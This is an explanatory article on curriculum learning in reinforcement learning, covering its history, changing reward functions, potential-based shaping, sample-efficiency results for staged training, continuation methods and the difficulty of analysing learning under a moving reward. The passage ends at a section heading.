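# Curriculum learning as a sequence of changing task rewards: what theory explains and how fast to raise the difficulty

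## What is a curriculum, and how does it change the reward?

Curriculum learning trains a machine-learning system on easy tasks before hard ones. The curriculum is the sequence of tasks, and it ends at the target task, the one the designer wants done. Human teaching follows this pattern almost everywhere. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Quick Chess, a set of games that introduces children to chess. The first game has only pawns on a five-by-five board. The second adds a king and a new aim, keeping the king alive. Later games add more pieces and a larger board until the child is playing chess.

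In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Each new task in a curriculum usually brings a new reward, so the quantity being maximized changes during training. Most reinforcement learning theory deals with a fixed reward. We therefore need to explain why training on earlier rewards should help with the final one, and the curriculum's designer needs a way to decide when to move on to the next task.

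### From pigeons to neural networks

The idea came from animal training. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner began a project to train pigeons to guide missiles. He developed a technique called shaping. *Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theory* describes how the trainer first gives food for a rough approximation to the wanted behaviour, then requires closer approximations as the animal improves. Animals trained this way did things no member of their species had done before. *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (Foglino, Christakou and Leonetti, 2019) quotes Skinner's explanation that "nature had simply never arranged effective sequences of schedules".

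Half a century later, the psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman tried the same thing on a neural network. *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences of an artificial language, some with nested relative clauses. When trained on the whole language from the start, the network failed even on its training sentences. Elman then split training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences, the second had 7,500 simple and 2,500 complex ones, and the mix kept shifting in equal steps until the fifth had only complex sentences, again 10,000 of them. With this schedule, the network learned the grammar and handled new sentences too. Elman got similar results by using the full mix of sentences throughout and increasing the network's memory from three or four words at first to no limit at the end.

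Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the method in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). They noted that in 1999 Rohde and Plaut had already seriously questioned Elman's case for starting small. Bengio and colleagues ran their experiments in supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answers, and described a curriculum as "a sequence of training criteria". This description applies almost unchanged to reinforcement learning, with rewards in place of criteria.

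### A learner on a grid

Suppose the learner is a robot on a seven-by-seven grid. The state, s, is the square it stands on, and its actions, a, are steps north, south, east or west. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After every step, the learner receives a number called the reward, r(s,a). The step onto the north-east corner earns 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. This reward is sparse because the learner earns nothing until it completes the whole task.

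The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The shortest route from the south-west corner takes 12 steps, so with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9¹¹, about 0.31. A learner that arrives on its fortieth step gets about 0.016, and one that never arrives gets 0. The value of a state is the average return from that state onwards under a given policy. Under the best policy, a square three steps from the goal has a value of 0.81.

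In most modern systems the policy depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Write J(θ) for the expected return from the start. Policy-gradient methods change θ a little at a time in the direction that raises J. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then makes the change

Δθ = η G Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where η is a small step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the actions just taken more probable, and the return G sets how far to go. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, use this rule for a learner that takes a single action per episode, which makes it simple enough to analyse exactly. On the grid, an episode that never reaches the corner has G = 0 and changes nothing, which is the root of the trouble with sparse rewards.

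### A family of rewards

Now let the reward depend on a task parameter, λ, which may be one number or several. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, write it as r_λ(s,a). The squares, the moves and the effects of the moves stay as they were. On the grid, λ could be the distance from the start to the rewarded square, with λ = 1 for the square next door and λ = 12 for the far corner. A curriculum is then a function λ(t) of training time that begins at an easy task, λ(0), and finishes at the target task, λ(T). At time t the learner climbs

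J_λ(t)(θ) = the expected return of policy π under the reward r_λ(t).

Adamczyk and colleagues' mathematics requires λ(t) to be smooth, but most curricula in practice change λ in jumps, or switches. For example, a learner that has mastered λ = 1 steps straight onto the rewarded square. If the designer then moves the reward to the far corner, the policy and the grid stay the same, but the expected return falls almost to zero because the learner has never had a reason to prefer any direction beyond that first square.

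Some definitions are wider. Vastola and colleagues count any prescribed schedule of task or learning settings as a curriculum, including a schedule for how much the learner explores. Narvekar and colleagues let the states and actions change as well, as they must when the chessboard gets larger.

### Path, order and pacing

The notation λ(t) combines three decisions: which tasks the curriculum passes through (the path), their order, and the pacing. Pacing is how long training stays at each point, and so how fast difficulty rises.

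Bassich, Foglino and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function*, separate a curriculum's path from its pacing. Their "mapping function" turns a difficulty between 0 and 1 into a task. In their maze example, a difficulty of 0.3 starts the learner at 30% of the greatest possible distance from the goal. A "progression function" sets the difficulty at each moment of training. A designer can change how fast the learner moves through the same mazes by changing only the progression function.

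Tasks that differ in kind have no obvious order, unlike tasks that differ only in a single number such as distance. Foglino and colleagues start from a finite set of candidate tasks and treat every sequence without repeats as a possible curriculum, including the empty sequence, which means training directly on the target task. Three candidates give 16 curricula and seven give 13,700. The only way to score a curriculum is to train a learner on it, so they use search methods that try a small share of the possibilities.

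One experiment by Bengio and colleagues varied only the pacing. A network first learned to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moved on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general. The switch came after 0 to 128 passes through the data, and training lasted at most 256 passes. Switching at 128, the latest point they tried, gave the best results on new images. Since training on the easy shapes alone gave poor results, switching later must eventually make results worse, but the experiment did not test late enough switches to show when. Extra data do not explain the gain, because a network that saw both sets of shapes together from the start did only about as well as one that switched at pass 16.

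The usual division of curriculum learning does not treat pacing as a separate part. Narvekar and colleagues divide the subject into task generation, which produces the intermediate tasks; sequencing, which orders them; and transfer, which carries what the learner has acquired from one task to the next. (When only the reward changes, transfer can be as simple as keeping θ.) *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) still describes this division as "generally accepted". Narvekar and colleagues discuss when to leave a task separately, as a matter of stopping criteria. They observe that designers typically wait until performance stops improving, and that this is not always necessary.

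### Changing the reward, or changing the mix

The simplest kind of curriculum moves the goal, as on the grid above. Another kind changes the weights of several reward terms. Adamczyk and colleagues put a reward in each of two opposite corners of a seven-by-seven grid. The total reward is r = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂, where φ₁ is 1 in the first corner and 0 elsewhere, and φ₂ is defined the same way for the second corner. As the weight shifts from one corner to the other, the learner's preference stays the same for a while, then switches around λ₁ = λ₂. Equal changes in λ can therefore change behaviour by very different amounts. A designer can also increase the number of steps needed to earn a reward, for example by asking the learner to visit one marked square, then two in the right order, then three. The state then has to record which squares the learner has already visited. In all these cases the reward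 function changes, so the same action in the same state can earn a different reward than before.

Elman's curriculum, by contrast, changed only how often each sentence appeared. A correct prediction on a given sentence counted for as much in phase five as it would have in phase one. Curricula over a dataset of problems are usually of this type, and *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (2018) defines a syllabus this way, as a "time-varying sequence of distributions over tasks". Curricula that move the learner's starting point are also of this type, because what counts as success stays the same. In a 1996 study described by Narvekar and colleagues, Asada and colleagues taught a robot to shoot a ball into a goal by starting it close to the goal and then farther and farther away.

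A changing mix can still be written as a changing reward, on average. Let Jᵢ(θ) be the expected return on problem i, and let wᵢ(λ) be the share of training that problem i receives. The learner then climbs

J_λ(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(λ) Jᵢ(θ).

Suppose instead that the scheduler, meaning the person or program that picks the learner's next task, always draws problem i with a fixed probability pᵢ and multiplies its reward by wᵢ(λ)/pᵢ. The sum is the same. For example, if easy and hard problems are drawn equally often, multiplying the easy rewards by 1.5 and the hard ones by 0.5 gives REINFORCE the same average update as drawing three easy problems for every hard one, and only the noise in the updates differs.

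Bengio and colleagues define a curriculum using such weights. Each example's weight may rise during training but never fall, and the variety of the examples must keep growing. Neither Elman's schedule nor a goal that moves across a grid meets this definition. Elman's schedule fails because its last phase has no simple sentences left.

The two kinds of change affect the best policy differently. If the learner can see which problem it is facing, and its policy is flexible enough to treat each problem separately, then the best policy is the same for every mix in which all the problems appear. *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019) proves something close to this for supervised learning, showing that under mild conditions what it calls an ideal curriculum does not change the best solution. Moving the reward from one corner to the opposite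 one does change the best policy, because the best policy for the first corner takes the learner away from the second. But if the learner observes the goal's position as part of the state, a moving goal becomes a changing mix of problems, all of which a single policy can solve.

### Reward shaping that leaves the aim alone

In reinforcement learning, "shaping" has drifted from Skinner's meaning and now usually refers to extra reward that a designer adds to the task's own reward to guide the learner. This extra reward can teach the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the learner rode in a loop and collected the bonus on every lap.

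Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ(s) of the state, called a potential, and adds

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over an episode of T steps the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, and what remains is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero where episodes end, that leaves −Φ(s₀), which no action can affect. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stands. On the grid, with γ = 1 and Φ equal to minus the distance from the corner, a step closer earns 1 and a step away costs 1, so every route from the far corner to the goal collects a bonus of exactly 12, loops included.

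The cancellation works only if the episode reaches a terminal state or never ends. If a time limit stops the episode at an arbitrary square, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and can favour one policy over another. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form may make an inferior policy optimal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can do this. Small bonuses at every step can also teach a learner to put off finishing.

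A curriculum lacks this protection by design. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes adding to a reward from replacing it, and switching from r_λ to a new r_λ replaces it. Adamczyk and colleagues note that potential-based bonuses are directions in the space of task parameters in which λ can move without changing the best behaviour. A curriculum that moved only in those directions would never change the task.

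Potential-based shaping and curricula both change where the learner starts. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for learners that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting estimates and leaving the reward alone. The bonus can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on the potential. Foglino and colleagues describe curricula in nearly the same terms. A learner that can represent every value exactly and try every action often enough will find the best policy from any starting point. Realistic learners can do neither, so the policy they reach depends on where they start, and the earlier tasks are meant to give them a good starting point for the last one. With shaping, the designer has to specify that starting point in advance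 as Φ, whereas in a curriculum the learner reaches it by training on other rewards, and its quality depends on which rewards those were and how long each one lasted.

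## Why can easier tasks make a hard task learnable?

Suppose a task requires six actions in a row. At each step the learner has ten options, only one of them right, and it gets a reward only if all six actions are right. An untrained learner picks at random, so it succeeds with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under direct training, meaning on the target task from the start, it needs a million attempts on average to get its first reward. Until then every return is zero, so REINFORCE leaves the policy unchanged.

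A curriculum can split the same task into six stages. The first stage rewards the learner for getting the first action right, the second for getting the first two right, and so on. If the learner has mastered the earlier actions when a stage begins, only the new action still depends on chance, and the first reward takes ten attempts on average. The six stages then take about 60 attempts, because the waiting times for the six actions add up instead of multiplying as they do in direct training.

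A real learner needs more than 60 attempts, because one success shifts the policy only slightly towards the rewarded actions and mastering a step takes many successes. Mastery is also never perfect. If the learner gets each earlier action right 90% of the time, the wait in the sixth stage rises from 10 attempts to 17, and the total from 60 to 79. Even at 50%, the total is only 630. But errors compound in longer tasks. In a task of a hundred actions, a learner that gets each earlier one right 90% of the time would wait about 340,000 attempts for the first reward of the last stage.

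The example also assumes that the right actions in a short task are still right in a longer one. *TorsionNet* (Gogineni, Xu and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the number of trials depends on this assumption. The system searches for the stable shapes of flexible molecules by choosing one of six angles for each rotatable bond. In one family of molecules, each member has one more bond than the last. Searching all the shapes of a molecule with t bonds takes about 6ᵗ trials, so learning ten molecules separately could take about 73 million. If the best angles for each molecule remain the best in the next, the learner has to search only the new bond, and ten molecules take about 60 trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. But if up to three of the old angles may also have to change, the bound for each new molecule rises from 6 trials to 6⁴, or 1,296. The proof also requires the learner to solve every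 molecule exactly before moving on.

### When the stages cost less than the whole

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, put the comparison in a general form. Let N(π′|π) be the number of samples a learner needs to get from policy π to policy π′. The learner starts with policy π₀, the best policies for the successive stages are π₁, π₂ and so on, and π_L is the best policy for the target task. A curriculum then needs fewer samples than direct training if and only if

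N(π₁|π₀) + N(π₂|π₁) + … + N(π_L|π_L₋₁) < N(π_L|π₀).

A curriculum saves attempts only if its stages together take fewer attempts than direct training, and this condition can easily fail. Suppose a task requires six correct actions and the learner already gets each one right 90% of the time. Direct training then takes 1.9 attempts on average to reach a first reward, while six stages at about 1.1 attempts each take 6.7 in total. The break-even point for six actions is a success rate of about 70% per action. Above that rate, the curriculum takes more attempts than direct training.

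Bu and colleagues measure difficulty with the coverage coefficient, C. They divide each possible output's probability under the best policy by its probability under the learner's current policy, and C is the largest of these ratios. When a task has a single right output and the best policy always produces it, C is 1 divided by the success rate, the probability that the learner solves the task in one attempt. For the six actions, C is a million from the untrained policy to the target, and 10 from each stage to the next.

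Getting one right output with probability 1 − δ takes about C log(1/δ) attempts. With C = 10, a 99% chance of success takes around 45 attempts. Learning takes more samples when wrong reasoning can also produce the right answer, because the learner must then distinguish a slightly better choice from slightly worse ones that also earn rewards. The number of samples then grows roughly as C².

The gain is exponential when a curriculum of L stages divides the difficulty evenly, so that each stage takes about the L-th root of the number of attempts direct training needs. If one stage takes c attempts, the curriculum takes L × c and direct training takes c^L. The stages need not be exactly equal, but the total depends mostly on the largest jump in difficulty. In the six-action task, two stages of three actions each take about 2,000 attempts in total. A stage of one action followed by a stage of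 five takes about 100,000, nearly all of them in the second stage.

### Longer chains and shorter hints

Bu and colleagues then look for this structure in language models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They treat each chain as a path down a tree. At every step the model chooses one of roughly d legal next steps, and only one chain of k steps is correct. They assume that the base model, before reinforcement learning, chooses each legal step with equal probability. It then produces the correct chain with a probability of about d^−(k+1), which includes an extra factor of 1/d because the model must also stop at the right point.

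They analyse two curricula. The depth-increasing curriculum cuts the chain off after one step, then two, and so on, and rewards the correct intermediate result each time. The hint-decreasing curriculum gives the model the beginning of a correct chain to complete, and shortens that beginning at each stage. Under this second curriculum, the model learns the last steps first, much as Asada's robot began close to the goal.

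With either curriculum, training by REINFORCE needs at most about (k+1)d² samples, while direct training needs at least about d^(2k+2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 8 and k = 3, these bounds are about 256 and 17 million samples. The squares appear because a wrong chain can reach the right answer by luck. Within a curriculum stage, choosing the right step raises the chance of a reward by only about 1/d, and detecting a difference that small takes about d² samples. In direct training, choosing the right first step raises the chance of a reward by only about 1/d^(k+1), because it helps only if all the later steps are also right.

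These results require a designer who can check the result at every depth or who has correct chains from which to cut hints. The base model must already be able to carry out each basic operation, such as an addition, because training changes only which earlier item the model uses next. The results also depend on equal probabilities. If the base model gave one necessary step a chance of one in a million, the stage that introduced this step would be as hard as the whole six-action task.

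The comparison is also somewhat uneven because, in the proof, direct training makes one large update to the policy while the curriculum makes k + 1, one per stage. The lower bound for direct training applies to this plain gradient method, and Bu and colleagues note that methods that exploit a problem's structure across samples can do better.

Bu and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection. In one task, the input is eight random bits and the model must determine whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd. Both curricula solved it with 76 samples, while direct training needed 1,600,076. They then repeated the comparison using up to 1,000 small updates with each of four optimizers (the algorithms that turn gradients into updates). The curricula were much faster with all four. Direct training made almost no progress with Adam and AdamW, and slow progress with the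 other two.

The gains were far smaller on more realistic problems. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), MATH (mathematics problems) and Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks). The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved at least once, averaged over nine limits on the number of attempts per problem, from 1 to 256.

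| Problems | No curriculum | Depth-increasing | Hint-decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 36.0 | 40.5 | 42.6 |
| MATH | 36.3 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
| Blocksworld | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

On MATH, the hint-decreasing curriculum did worse than no curriculum. These results don't refute the theorem, because the runs without a curriculum drew equally from all the training levels. The model therefore practised easy problems throughout, which is not direct training. The hint-decreasing runs had a different advantage, because they also trained the model to imitate parts of the worked solutions.

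Easy problems may help even when they come in no particular order. Bu and colleagues report that Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar proved in 2025 that hints of random length are enough to turn an exponential search into a polynomial one.

### Learning the skills before combining them

The curricula of Bu and colleagues reduce the number of steps the learner must get right before it earns a reward. A curriculum can also split a task into skills without changing the task's length. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024) analyses a solvable model of this kind of curriculum.

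In their model, an episode consists of T yes-or-no choices, and the learner changes its policy only if all T are right. Each choice depends on K skills. A skill is a weighted sum of a long list of random inputs, with fixed weights. The full task combines the outputs of the K skills in a second weighted sum, whose sign gives the right choice. The learner has the same structure, with a separate module for each skill, and must learn both the weights within each skill and the weights that combine the skills. Under the curriculum, it practises each skill alone until its accuracy is close to the best it can reach, and then trains on the full task.

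Consider one skill on its own. Let R measure how well the learner's rule matches the right one, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. Early in training, each choice is right with a probability of about 1/2 + R/π. Getting one choice right has no effect unless the other T − 1 are also right, so R grows at the rate

dR/dz ≈ (η/√(2π)) (1/2 + R/π)^(T−1),

where η is the step size and z is the number of episodes divided by the number of inputs. Solving this equation gives a learning time of about

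2^(T−2) / (η(T−2)),

up to a constant factor. With η = 1, the formula gives 11 for T = 8 and 102 for T = 12. Most of that time passes at the beginning, when the learner is still guessing and rarely gets a whole episode right.

The full curriculum takes time on the order of K·2^(T−2) + P₀^(2−T), where P₀ is the probability that a single choice is right when the learner starts the full task. Because the learner already knows the skills by then, P₀ is usually well above 1/2, so the second term is small and nearly all the training time goes into the separate skills.

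Direct training takes about as long as learning one skill, multiplied by a penalty for combining the skills badly at the start. For two skills, this penalty is

1 / [(V₁⁰V₁\*)² + (V₂⁰V₂\*)²],

where V₁⁰ and V₂⁰ are the weights that the learner first gives to the two skills, and V₁\* and V₂\* are the right weights. Suppose the right weights are equal, 0.71 each, and the learner starts with them. The penalty is 2, about the same as the cost of learning two skills separately, so the curriculum saves almost nothing. If the learner instead starts with weights of 0.97 and 0.26 when the right ones are 0.26 and 0.97, the penalty is 8. A learner that gives a skill little weight also makes only small changes to it, so it is slow to improve the skill that matters most. Here the curriculum would save up to three quarters of the time. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that the advantage grew with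 T and with the mismatch between the starting weights and the right ones.

Both times still contain the factor 2^(T−2). The curriculum divides the task into skills, but the learner practises each skill in episodes of T choices and earns a reward only by getting all of them right. Splitting up the skills therefore changes only the number in front of the exponential. Shorter episodes would reduce the exponent. By the same formula, learning a skill takes about a fiftieth as long in episodes of three choices as in episodes of twelve.

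The curriculum also helped when Lee and colleagues added random noise to the updates. With a lot of noise in the combining weights and little in the skills, the learner succeeded with the curriculum and failed without it, because learning the skills first separated the two sources of noise. When the noise in the skills was large, the learner failed with or without the curriculum.

Direct training could still work in this model, partly because the skills improved somewhat in sequence even without a curriculum. The skill with the best-matched weight improved first, which made fully correct episodes more common and so sped up learning of the other skill. The skills in this model were independent by construction, but real skills may overlap. Lee and colleagues suspect that overlap would make curricula more useful, because practising one skill would also improve another.

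### Smoothing the objective

Curricula can also help in supervised learning, which has no rewards, so rare rewards cannot be the whole explanation. For supervised learning, Bengio and colleagues proposed an explanation based on local optima, which are parameter settings that no small change can improve, although better settings may exist elsewhere. Gradient methods can get stuck at these points.

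Continuation methods try to avoid poor local optima by starting with a simpler objective. The designer defines a family of costs C_λ(θ), where C₀ is easy to minimize and C₁ is the cost that matters. The method first minimizes C₀, then raises λ gradually and keeps θ at a minimum as the cost changes. Usually C₀ is a heavily smoothed version of C₁. The standard way to smooth a function f, which *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) sets out, is to average it over random changes to its input:

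F_s(θ) = the average of f(θ + s·z),

where z is Gaussian noise and s sets the amount of smoothing. With a large s, small bumps and dips disappear and only the broad shape of f remains. Bengio and colleagues suggested that easy examples play the part of the smoothed cost.

Their shape-recognition experiment gives this idea some support, because switching to the harder shapes later gave better results. Each network trained on the harder shapes until its error on held-out images stopped falling, so the differences suggest the networks reached different local optima. But Bengio and colleagues also saw gains on problems whose cost function has only one minimum. These problems have no poor optimum to avoid, and the curriculum only made learning faster. The benefits in supervised learning may also be modest. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur that found only marginal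 gains on standard benchmarks.

Smoothing does not help with the six-action task. The expected return of a random policy is already an average over all action sequences, yet a learner that samples from it still gets no reward in 999,999 of a million attempts. A curriculum helps because it rewards partial success. Continuation instead helps when a learner gets useful feedback but is led by it to a poor solution.

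Smoothing can also lead the learner to the wrong maximum. Suppose the return depends on a single parameter and has two maxima, a broad hill of height 1 and width 2 and, ten units away, a narrow peak of height 2 and width 0.1. With s = 1, smoothing lowers the hill to 0.89 and the peak to 0.20, so a learner that climbs the smoothed return goes to the hill. The peak becomes higher than the hill only when s falls below about 0.17. By then the learner is at the top of the hill and every small step lowers the return, so reducing s more slowly would not help.

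Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) proved in *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* that continuation reaches the global optimum under two conditions. They smoothed the cost by averaging it over a ball of radius δ and halved δ at each stage.

- When the radius falls from δ to δ/2, the minimum of the smoothed cost moves by at most δ/2.
- Within a distance of 3δ from its minimum, the smoothed cost is shaped like a bowl, with at least a fixed amount of curvature.

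The learner then ends each stage close enough to the next minimum to find it. In the hill-and-peak example, the best point jumps ten units when the smoothing is only 0.17 wide, which breaks the first condition.

The proof also gives the relative length of each stage. Each stage must end closer to its minimum than the one before and takes about four times as many steps, so the last stage takes about three quarters of the total.

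Later work has loosened these requirements. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) replaces the bowl with the weaker condition that the smoothed cost has only one flat point in the region. *Homotopy Analysis for Tensor PCA* (2016) proves that, for one problem of recovering a signal from noisy data, a method can skip the intermediate stages, going straight from the fully smoothed cost to the original, and still reach the best optimum. For problems in general, *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (2023) finds no clear principle for choosing the starting function or the path, although the results depend heavily on both.

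Curricula in reinforcement learning have a further difficulty, because an easier task may not be a smoothed version of the target task. On the grid with rewards in two opposite corners, a learner that has mastered the route to the first corner and stopped exploring never reaches the second. It keeps walking to the first corner even when the reward there has almost gone, however slowly the designer shifts the reward weight to the second.

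## Why is learning under a changing reward hard to analyse?

Proofs that a reinforcement learning method works usually track the gap between the best possible return and the learner's return. Under a fixed reward, the best possible return is constant, so it is enough to show that every update shrinks the gap. When λ changes, the best possible return changes too, so the gap can grow even when an update improves the policy.

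*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a fixed-reward proof for a learner that takes one action per episode. The learner has one adjustable number for each action, and raising that number makes the action more probable. Let p be the probability of the best action and g the gap. The length of the gradient is then at least p × g, so learning stalls only if the gap has closed or the learner has stopped trying the best action. It follows that after t updates with exact gradients

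g ≤ 5 / (t · p_min²),

where p_min is the lowest value of p so far. For a learner that starts with ten equally probable actions, p never falls below 0.1, so 5,000 updates guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

If the learner has already trained on another reward, and that training lowered the probability of the action that the new reward favours to 0.001, the same formula guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after 50 million updates. A theorist can reapply the theorem after every switch, but this treats the policy left by earlier training as an arbitrary starting point, and possibly a bad one. To show that the earlier tasks helped, the theorist has to prove something about that policy.

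### Two reasons for the return to change

Suppose the task parameter moves from λ to λ′ and training then changes the policy's parameters from θ to θ′. The total change in return is

J_λ′(θ′) − J_λ(θ) = [J_λ′(θ) − J_λ(θ)] + [J_λ′(θ′) − J_λ′(θ)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new reward on the old policy, and the second is the effect of learning. When λ changes smoothly, the brackets become two rates of change. Adamczyk and colleagues build their theory of curricula on this split.

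On the grid, a learner that walks straight to a reward three squares away has a return of 0.81. The designer moves the reward one square further on, which lowers the best possible return to 0.73. At the old goal, the learner now picks one of four directions at random. If a wrong step ends the episode, the learner's return drops to 0.18, a change of −0.63 due to the reward. Training then raises it to 0.70, a change of +0.52 due to learning. The return has fallen by 0.11 overall, although the learner can still walk to the old goal and has also learned the step beyond it. Moving the reward closer to the start would instead raise the return without any learning.

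### How far behind the learner settles

The split leads to a simple estimate of how well a learner can follow a moving task. Suppose each update removes at least a fraction c of the gap, and each move of the task then adds at most δ. If g_k is the gap after k updates,

g_{k+1} ≤ (1 − c) g_k + δ.

Applying this repeatedly gives

g_k ≤ (1 − c)^k g₀ + δ/c.

The first term shrinks towards zero, so the gap settles at δ/c or less. With c = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that limit is 0.2. At a gap of 0.2, an update removes 5%, or 0.01, and the next change in the task adds 0.01 back. Doubling the pace δ doubles the limit to 0.4. If the task stops changing when the learner reaches the target task, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size within 45 updates, for example from 0.2 to 0.02.

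A designer can use the same inequality to set the pace. If the whole path adds 1 to the gap and is split into N equal moves, with one update per move, then δ = 1/N. Keeping the gap below 0.1 with c = 0.05 takes at least 200 moves. The designer needs values for both c and δ, and δ depends on how much value a policy can lose between neighbouring tasks.

### Falling behind under sparse reward

The estimate assumes that c is a constant. Under sparse reward it isn't, because the learner improves only when it succeeds.

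Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the gap at success rate p is 1 − p. Suppose also, optimistically, that c, the fraction of the gap each update removes, is proportional to the success rate, say c = 0.05p. Each update then removes 0.05p(1 − p) from the gap, which is at most 0.0125, reached at p = 1/2. If the task adds more than that to the gap at each move, the gap never settles.

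With δ = 0.01, the gap can settle at about 0.28. But if it ever exceeds 0.72, the learner falls further behind with every move. At a gap of 0.9, an update removes only 0.0045 while the task adds 0.01, and the next update removes even less. With a constant c, the learner always recovers from a setback, but here one jump in difficulty or a run of bad luck can leave it behind for good, even at a pace it had been following comfortably.

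Plain policy gradients behave worse than this. The gain from a small update is proportional to the square of the gradient's length, so it varies roughly as p²(1 − p)². When the success rate p is low, halving it cuts progress to about a quarter. A real learner also has to estimate the gradient from its own attempts. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 94% of batches of 64 attempts contain no success, and REINFORCE leaves the policy unchanged after those batches. Keeping the task fixed then helps little, and the designer may have to return to an easier one.

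### The learner collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine which states it visits, and earlier tasks have shaped those actions. A designer who changes the task therefore doesn't know exactly what the learner will see, as they would when switching image sets in supervised learning. Narvekar and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty in ordering tasks, since each task has to produce a policy that gathers useful experience in the next. They point out that random task order is a strong baseline in supervised learning but can do much worse in reinforcement learning for this reason.

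This dependence also appears in convergence proofs. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) gives a version of the gradient bound for tasks with many states. The bound is divided by the ratio of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the learner does, taken at the state where that ratio is largest. Suppose a learner trained to walk to one corner of the grid reaches the opposite corner once in 10,000 episodes, and the target task rewards only that opposite corner. The ratio is then about 10,000, so the guaranteed gradient is tiny.

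For a fixed reward, the gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/t if every state has some chance of being the starting state, which keeps the ratio finite. A robot that always starts in the south-west corner doesn't meet that condition.

### Small changes in reward, large changes in policy

Even in very simple tasks, a small change in λ can change the best policy greatly and leave the learner with much to relearn. Suppose a learner starts midway between two goals, one in the east worth 1.00 and one in the west worth 0.99. The best policy is to go east. Swapping the two values changes each goal's reward by only 0.01, but the best policy is then to go west.

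*The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that, in general, the best policy is a discontinuous function of the reward wherever two actions tie for best, because an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them switches the best policy to it. Splitting the probability equally between tied actions doesn't remove the discontinuity, because even the smallest bonus moves all of it to the favoured action. Away from ties, small changes in the reward usually don't change the best policy. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives the example of a reward equal to c times the learner's position. The best policy is to go right for every positive c and left for every negative c, so it changes only where c crosses zero.

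At first, the swap barely affects the learner, which gets 0.99 instead of 1.00 if it keeps going east. A proof can therefore track the return, which changes smoothly here, even though it cannot track the best policy. But the learner also has almost no incentive to change direction. If later changes lower the eastern goal to 0.50 while the western one stays at 1.00, the learner loses half the return by still going east.

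Adamczyk and colleagues avoid the jump by adding a bonus for randomness to the return, weighted by a temperature. At the temperature of 0.2 that they used on their grid, a learner choosing once between goals worth 1.00 and 0.99 would pick the better one 51% of the time. As the two values swap, the probability of picking that same goal falls smoothly to 49%. However, the learner goes to the worse goal almost half the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.001 makes it choose correctly 99.995% of the time, but its behaviour then changes nearly as abruptly at the swap as it would without the bonus.

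Even computing the new best return can take a lot of work. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) studied a planner that has already solved a task and must update its estimate of the best return each time the task changes. Each change alters just two transition probabilities, for one action in one state. They proved that in the worst case the work per change is nearly proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the length of an episode, which is about as much as solving the task again from scratch. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted strengthening of the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

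The result is a worst case, and the sequence of changes in the proof is very unlike any that a sensible designer would choose. Papadimitriou and Peng also found that handling a change takes much less computation if the task changes only by gaining new actions. The computation per change then depends on the episode length and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. A curriculum that only adds actions could therefore be easier to analyse than one that keeps changing what existing actions do.

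### The same target by different routes

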